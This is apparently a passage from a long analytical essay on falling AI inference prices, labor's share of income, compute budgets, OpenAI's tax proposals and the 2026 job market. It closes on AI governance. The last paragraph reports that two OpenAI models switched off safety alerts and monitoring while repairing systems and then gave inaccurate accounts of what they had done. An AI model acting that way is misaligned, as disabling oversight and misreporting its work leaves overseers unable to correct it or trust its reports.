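Someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model sees the largest savings. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asked instead how prices had changed across the market, as a statistical agency would. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability rating for each model, then fitted an equation to the monthly posted prices of about 500 models:

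log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month) + error.

Here α is a constant, β measures how much more a customer pays for a more capable model, and δ is the general price level in a given month. The change in δ shows how prices moved with capability held constant.

From January 2025 to July 2026, prices adjusted in this way fell by 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. That is about 1.7-fold a year, barely faster than Altman's version of Moore's law. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall over the first seven months of 2026.

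An index that tracked each model's own price fell by only 7% a year. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, so customers gain only if they switch.

Zhu's first version put the fall at about 52% a year and also reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling. The revised version withdraws the claim about price per task. Zhu had token counts from only one date, in the summer of 2026, and had applied them to earlier months. Three ways of calculating the trend gave conflicting answers about whether the price per task was rising or falling, and none of the three trends was statistically distinguishable from no change.

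### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From BERT to Frontier Agents* | Posted input price, GPT-3 to GPT-5.6 Luna | 2020 to 2026 | about 2-fold |
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Lowest token price at a fixed score | three years to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Lowest cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
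| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question at a fixed score | three years to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Posted token prices across the market, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

The age of the capability explains much of the spread in these estimates. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold, which fits the slowdown that Roodman and Bye describe. Epoch's 900-fold figure came from a new, short trend and left out the extra tokens that reasoning models use. The estimates from the two studies that count tokens are close, given the wide margins of error in *The Price of Progress*.

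Zhu's result is lower partly because it gives every model equal weight, however few customers use it. For 56 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu could weight prices by the number of tokens customers bought, which increased the yearly price fall from about 7-fold to about 22-fold. This small group is not representative, since its prices fell much faster than the market's even without weighting, but the result suggests that an unweighted average understates how much active buyers save.

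Contaminated tests also distort the results. If a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Zhu used ten benchmarks to link older models with newer ones and found signs of possible contamination in six. Removing those six reduced the estimated annual fall in price from 40% to 29%, or from 59% to 32% under another treatment of measurement error. The estimates changed even though the ranking of models stayed almost the same, because a price index depends on how far apart models are in capability as well as their order.

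Altman's wording, "the cost to use a given level of AI", is closest to the measure used by Gundlach and colleagues and by Roodman and Bye. On that measure, a tenfold fall each year is roughly right for a capability that models reached recently, but too fast for one they reached several years ago. A tenfold fall is much too fast for posted prices or the average model.

### The rising cost of the best models

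Customers who always want the best model have not seen their costs fall. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, though the rates are uncertain because each estimate comes from a handful of record-setting models. The cost rises because the amount of inference needed to set a record grows faster than the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

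Under the logarithmic returns in Altman's first observation, each equal gain in capability requires multiplying the resources spent. Ord has argued that capability bought with inference compute is a lasting cost, because customers pay for it at every use. Epoch AI replied that it may be temporary, since the price of a given level of capability falls quickly. If the price falls tenfold a year, a 3-fold increase takes about six months to reverse and an 18-fold increase about 15 months. A company that can wait that long avoids the increase, but one that competes on having the best model keeps paying more.

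The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the falling cost of a given level of capability matters more. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he summed up Epoch's study as "Smarter and cheaper" and argued that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies are also rapidly cutting the cost of older capabilities. GPT-5.6 Luna is a good example. But in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open models were the best value at low and middle costs on GPQA Diamond, with closed models ahead mainly at the highest scores. The leading companies' advantage at low cost is therefore recent, and Luna alone doesn't show that it will last.

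### Subsidies and unfinished work

If AI companies sell below cost, investors are paying part of the customer's bill and prices may have to rise again. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's post, Nils Lehr expected the curve to be much flatter if the companies' losses were added back.

Subsidies probably make some prices too low, but they can't explain a fall this steep for long. A company that began by charging its full cost and then cut prices 13-fold a year for two years, without lowering its own costs, would recover less than 1% of what it spent. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than twice what it spent on compute. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, estimated that many proprietary models sold at a substantial markup over the cost of running them. Open models have also become several times cheaper each year for a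 given score, even though the companies that host them didn't develop them and have less reason to sell at a loss.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a benchmark question has a known answer, while real work may need several attempts and a person to check the result. Another commenter, Mira, called the full cost of dependable work "the price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly. If a job takes $1 of AI and $20 of an employee's time to review, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI cuts the total from $21 to about $20.08. The review gets cheaper only if the model becomes reliable enough to need less of it.

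A matching score on one test doesn't guarantee equal ability on others, either. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's flagship 11 weeks earlier and cost five times as much per token. Luna did better on 9 of 23 benchmarks, including several of professional work. But on a test of finding information in very long texts, Luna scored 41% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%, so Luna was not an equivalent replacement for customers who needed that ability.

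### Whether lower prices lead to more use

In his second observation, Altman claims that "lower prices lead to much more use". Use has clearly grown by a larger factor than prices have fallen, since total spending has risen. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2025. If its prices halved each year, customers bought about 40 times as much in 2025 as in 2023. If prices fell tenfold a year, as Altman claims for a fixed capability, customers bought about 1,000 times as much, measured in units of constant capability. Both figures are rough because OpenAI also sells flat-rate subscriptions.

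Spending on computing power has grown quickly too. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year. These totals include the cost of developing new models, so they measure use less directly than revenue does.

It is less clear how much of the growth lower prices caused. Models improved over the same period and would have attracted customers even at a constant price. High demand may also have encouraged the price cuts. *Prices Tumble* reports that OpenAI's token prices fell by nearly 90% from March 2023 to November 2024, and lists interest in agents that use many tokens among the causes. A cleaner test would track how customers respond when an unchanged model becomes cheaper, but developers rarely cut the prices of existing models, so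 there are few cases to study.

Some of the extra use takes place within each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a model on SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant over the period they studied, even as the cost of reaching a given score fell, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

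## Capital, labor and the sharing of AI's benefits

Altman doesn't expect the benefits of AI to spread evenly without help. In *Three Observations*, he writes that technology tends to improve health and prosperity on average and over the long term, but that increasing equality "does not seem technologically determined". The balance of power between capital and labor may therefore need "early intervention". He suggests two remedies: giving everyone on Earth a compute budget, which is an allotment of AI computing power, or making AI as cheap as possible and letting people buy what they need.

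### How wages can fall while the economy grows

Suppose an economy produces $100 of output and pays workers $60 of it, a labor share of 60%. If automation cuts the share to 30%, output has to double to $200 for workers to earn $60 again. Even then, capital owners' income has risen from $40 to $140, so they have received the entire gain. If output rises by only 40%, roughly Barak's estimate of the gain from automating all cognitive labor, total wages fall by 30%.

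Whether the labor share falls as machines get cheaper depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. In a standard model, the ratio of capital's income to labor's is proportional to

(r/w)^(1−σ),

where r is the price of capital and w is the wage. The table starts from a labor share of 60% and makes capital ten times cheaper relative to labor.

| Elasticity of substitution | New labor share |
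|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 32% |

When capital gets cheaper and σ is below 1, firms buy more of it, but not enough to offset the lower price, so labor's share of income rises. When σ is above 1, firms replace so much labor with capital that capital's share rises. Haver Analytics describes the second case as a plausible reason for the fall in labor's share since 2000.

Altman expects the second case because an employer has little reason to pay a person more for a task than AI would cost. He told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that the balance between labor and capital changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, also expects income to shift sharply toward capital and thinks AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030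 (Fortune, 2026). A Brookings tax framework describes a first stage in which AI raises productivity while gradually displacing workers, and capital owners take a growing share of income.

The best reason to think workers will still gain is Jones's bottleneck model. As long as people have to do some of the tasks, cheap AI makes those tasks scarcer relative to everything else, so pay for them should rise. In software, Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 implies a rising labor share. Arvind Narayanan and Dario Amodei, who are on opposite sides of the debate, have both described jobs in these terms. Narayanan, a computer scientist who is skeptical about mass job losses, compares work to a sandwich in which the meat shrinks while the bun of checking and supervision grows. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%.

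But Amodei also predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The two views are compatible if the remaining 10% is temporary. An elasticity estimated while people still review the code can't be used to predict their pay once AI can review it too.

The share of income going to American workers has already fallen from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported by Popular Information. Total pay still grew, because output rose by much more than the 21% needed to offset that fall.

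AI probably explains little of this decline in labor's share. In a private-business series that Haver Analytics uses, the share fell by about 8 percentage points between 2000 and 2022, before most companies had any use for generative AI. Data from the series through early 2026 showed no further fall of the kind many people expect from AI. Tax planning also explains part of the decline, since many owners of professional firms now report their earnings as profits instead of wages. The economists Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to this change, according to econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*

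### What a compute budget would be worth

Altman had described a version of the compute budget on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, calling it "universal basic compute". He imagined that everyone might get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, resell or donate to something like cancer research.

People can spend cash on rent, and a share in a company entitles them to part of its profits, but compute is an input, so they have to find a good use for it or a buyer. It would be most valuable to the people Altman mentions at the end of his essay, who have talent but lack the resources to express it. A laid-off bookkeeper would gain less. If everyone receives the same allotment, anything AI can produce without much human help will sell for about the cost of the compute, so the bookkeeper can't make a living by reselling it.

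The value of the allotment also depends on how it is defined. A fixed number of tokens worth $1,000 at the start would be worth $1 after three years if prices fell tenfold a year, or about $200 at the 1.7-fold rate that Zhu found across the market. The tokens would still do the same work, but by then almost anyone could afford it. A fixed sum to spend on AI would buy more of today's capability each year, though not necessarily more of the best models, which have become more expensive to run. A fixed fraction of the world's computing power, the closest of the three to Altman's 2024 idea, would grow with the industry, but it would be the hardest to arrange because someone would have to claim it from the companies that own the chips.

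Altman doesn't say who would pay to give everyone access to AI. Giving $100 of AI a year to each of about 8 billion people would cost about $800 billion. That is nearly as much as companies were investing in data centers each year by late 2026, and more than any AI company could cover from its revenue.

OpenAI has since moved toward public funding. In August 2025, its policy chief argued for a "Right to AI" in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, and the company included the idea in its 2026 policy proposals. Tech Policy Press objects that OpenAI is asking governments to treat AI like electricity or the internet and even to subsidize access. Such a subsidy would become revenue for OpenAI and its competitors, so a policy meant to correct the balance between capital and labor would begin by paying the owners of capital.

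Making AI cheaper avoids that problem, since private investors bear the cost and nobody has to administer an allotment. It also helps people as consumers, but it doesn't protect their wages, because cheaper AI lowers what an employer will pay a person for the same work. A worker who earns $3,000 a month and spends $1,200 of it on rent has $1,800 left. If pay falls to $2,000 and the price of everything except housing halves, the $800 left after rent buys what $1,600 used to, slightly less than before. Altman expects land to become more expensive, and if rent also goes up by $300, the remaining $500 buys only what $1,000 used to.

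### From the 2021 tax plan to the 2026 proposals

Altman's oldest and most specific plan is in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". He predicted that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero and proposed taxing capital instead of labor. Each year, an American Equity Fund would collect 2.5% of the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land, payable in dollars, and distribute both to all adult citizens. Altman estimated that after a decade each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year. The payments would rise with company values.

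In his 2024 remarks, Altman replaced shares and dollars with computing power, and in the 2025 essay he mentioned the compute budget only as one of several "strange-sounding ideas" he was open to. In March 2026, he told the infrastructure conference, "I don't think anyone knows what to do." He reasoned that people would already have acted if there were an easy answer that everyone accepted, so he may have meant that no plan has enough support. Futurism was harsher, accusing him of acknowledging painful truths that he has no plan to act on. In December 2025, Altman had said he was "not a long-term jobs doomer", though he expected a painful adjustment over the next few years.

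OpenAI published its own proposals less than four weeks after the conference. The 13-page document suggests higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and new "taxes related to automated labor", as quoted by CFO Dive. These are partly meant to protect Social Security and Medicaid, which depend on taxes on wages. The document also proposes safety nets that expand automatically, trials of a 32-hour work week, and a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens.

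OpenAI's proposal is close to the 2021 plan but leaves out the most important numbers. Mentat's *The robot tax, rebranded* points out that OpenAI dropped the 2.5% rate, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* notes that the document gives no tax rates. According to The Decoder, it leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance the fund. A former Senate staff member told Fortune (2026) that most of the ideas had come up in Senate forums on AI in 2023 and 2024, though she gave OpenAI credit for putting them in writing.

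The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* explains that a tax on AI can't both slow its adoption and raise a lot of money, because a tax heavy enough to discourage AI use leaves little to tax. Such a tax would also work against Altman's aim of making AI cheap. The capital taxes he proposed in 2021 have less of this conflict because they fall on the value of all large companies and land.

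OpenAI calls the ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory". It offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. It had received more than 400 responses by June.

### The labor market by December 2026

At the end of 2026, American employers were hiring much less than they normally would in a healthy economy, but there was no wave of layoffs. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). It fell only because 178,000 people left the labor force that month. Payrolls shrank by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Hourly wages had risen 3% in a year and prices 3.7%, so the average worker could buy slightly less than a year earlier.

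Economists disagreed about the cause. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers had few idle people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a "low hire, low fire" economy. Low layoffs fit either account. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of payrolls, and new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

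Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total for three and a half years is only 13% of all US layoffs in September 2026. Goldman also estimated that construction employment linked to data centers had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction generally. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that employers never advertise, while the construction figure estimates extra employment that will end when the buildings are finished. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. A laid-off graphic designer is also unlikely to get one of the new jobs as an electrician.

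The layoff count also depends on the reasons companies give. Altman has accused some of "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI tools did not become less capable in those five months, so the fall probably had more to do with changes in business plans, or in the reasons companies give, than with what AI can do. Goldman's separate model, which tries to include hiring that never took place, put AI's net effect at a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

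Young workers provide the clearest evidence of harm. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of US workers through June 2026. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the study found no widespread displacement across the economy. This would happen if companies kept their existing staff but stopped hiring juniors to replace those who moved on. Altman compared his software agents to junior workers.

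AI may not be responsible for the whole gap. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, cites similar findings from the United States and Britain, in which hiring began to decline in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so something else probably started the decline. But the gap has continued to widen since 2025, which is harder to explain by earlier events.

Goldman expects the larger effects to come later. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that the transition to AI could displace up to 9% of workers, and found that automation has mostly eliminated jobs during recessions. The share of Americans in routine work dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. If AI follows that pattern, low unemployment in a growing economy is weak evidence that workers are safe, but the delay would leave time for the early intervention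 that Altman recommended.

### Individual empowerment and safety

Altman's concern about power extends beyond wages to authoritarian surveillance. He presents individual empowerment, including more open-source releases, as the alternative, and says it will require trade-offs with safety.

Open models involve a trade-off between user freedom and safety. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using it even if a government or company wants to cut off access. For the same reason, the developer can't withdraw the model from someone who uses it to plan an attack. Altman says some safety limits will be necessary and unpopular, but gives no example.

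OpenAI followed through to some extent, releasing open-weight models in August 2025 that Willison called "really good". But releasing models can also serve a company's own interests. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison quotes from court evidence, Altman proposed publishing a small model partly because it would discourage rivals and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

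*All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory that followed a discussion with Altman, makes a stronger argument for spreading power. It argues that even a well-behaved AI can't replace democratic checks and balances, and that developers must build the distribution of power into AI from the start, because centralized means may never lead to a decentralized future.

In a review published soon after the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that both of Altman's paths assume people stay in charge. He thinks AI is turning from a tool into an agent that will compete with humans and outperform them at almost everything. Altman promises everyone "unlimited genius" but never considers that people might lose control of it, or what would happen if they used it against one another. Mowshowitz also thinks Altman tries to justify going faster by presenting caution as a route to tyranny.

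Mowshowitz had a similar complaint about jobs. OpenAI had suggested at the Paris summit that it could design AI to complement workers instead of replacing them. He replied that this would achieve little unless every other developer did the same, since replacing workers is more profitable, and concluded that OpenAI had no plan.

Altman's omission is hard to excuse as ignorance, since in 2015 he called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer. The best defense of the essay is that it is about economics and does mention "major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety". His later statements answer Mowshowitz better. In "The Gentle Singularity", published four months after the essay, he proposed first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people want in the long term, and then making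 superintelligence cheap and widely available. OpenAI's 2026 proposals include plans for containing AI systems that escape human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

In October 2026, Altman discussed three ways of governing superintelligence with OpenAI's staff, according to The Information, as relayed in Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026). An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect the most capable models, the leading laboratories could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop the others. Altman preferred the first and rejected the third. The discussion addressed both loss of control and concentrated power, so the criticism that he ignores the danger is no longer accurate.

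The criticism that Altman has no plan still has merit. He also told the staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree, which is the same problem Mowshowitz saw in the promise to complement workers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hoped to launch a joint standards body around the end of 2026, but were still arguing over whether it should test models itself. OpenAI also disclosed that two of its models had wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair its systems that October, then gave answers that did not match what they had done.
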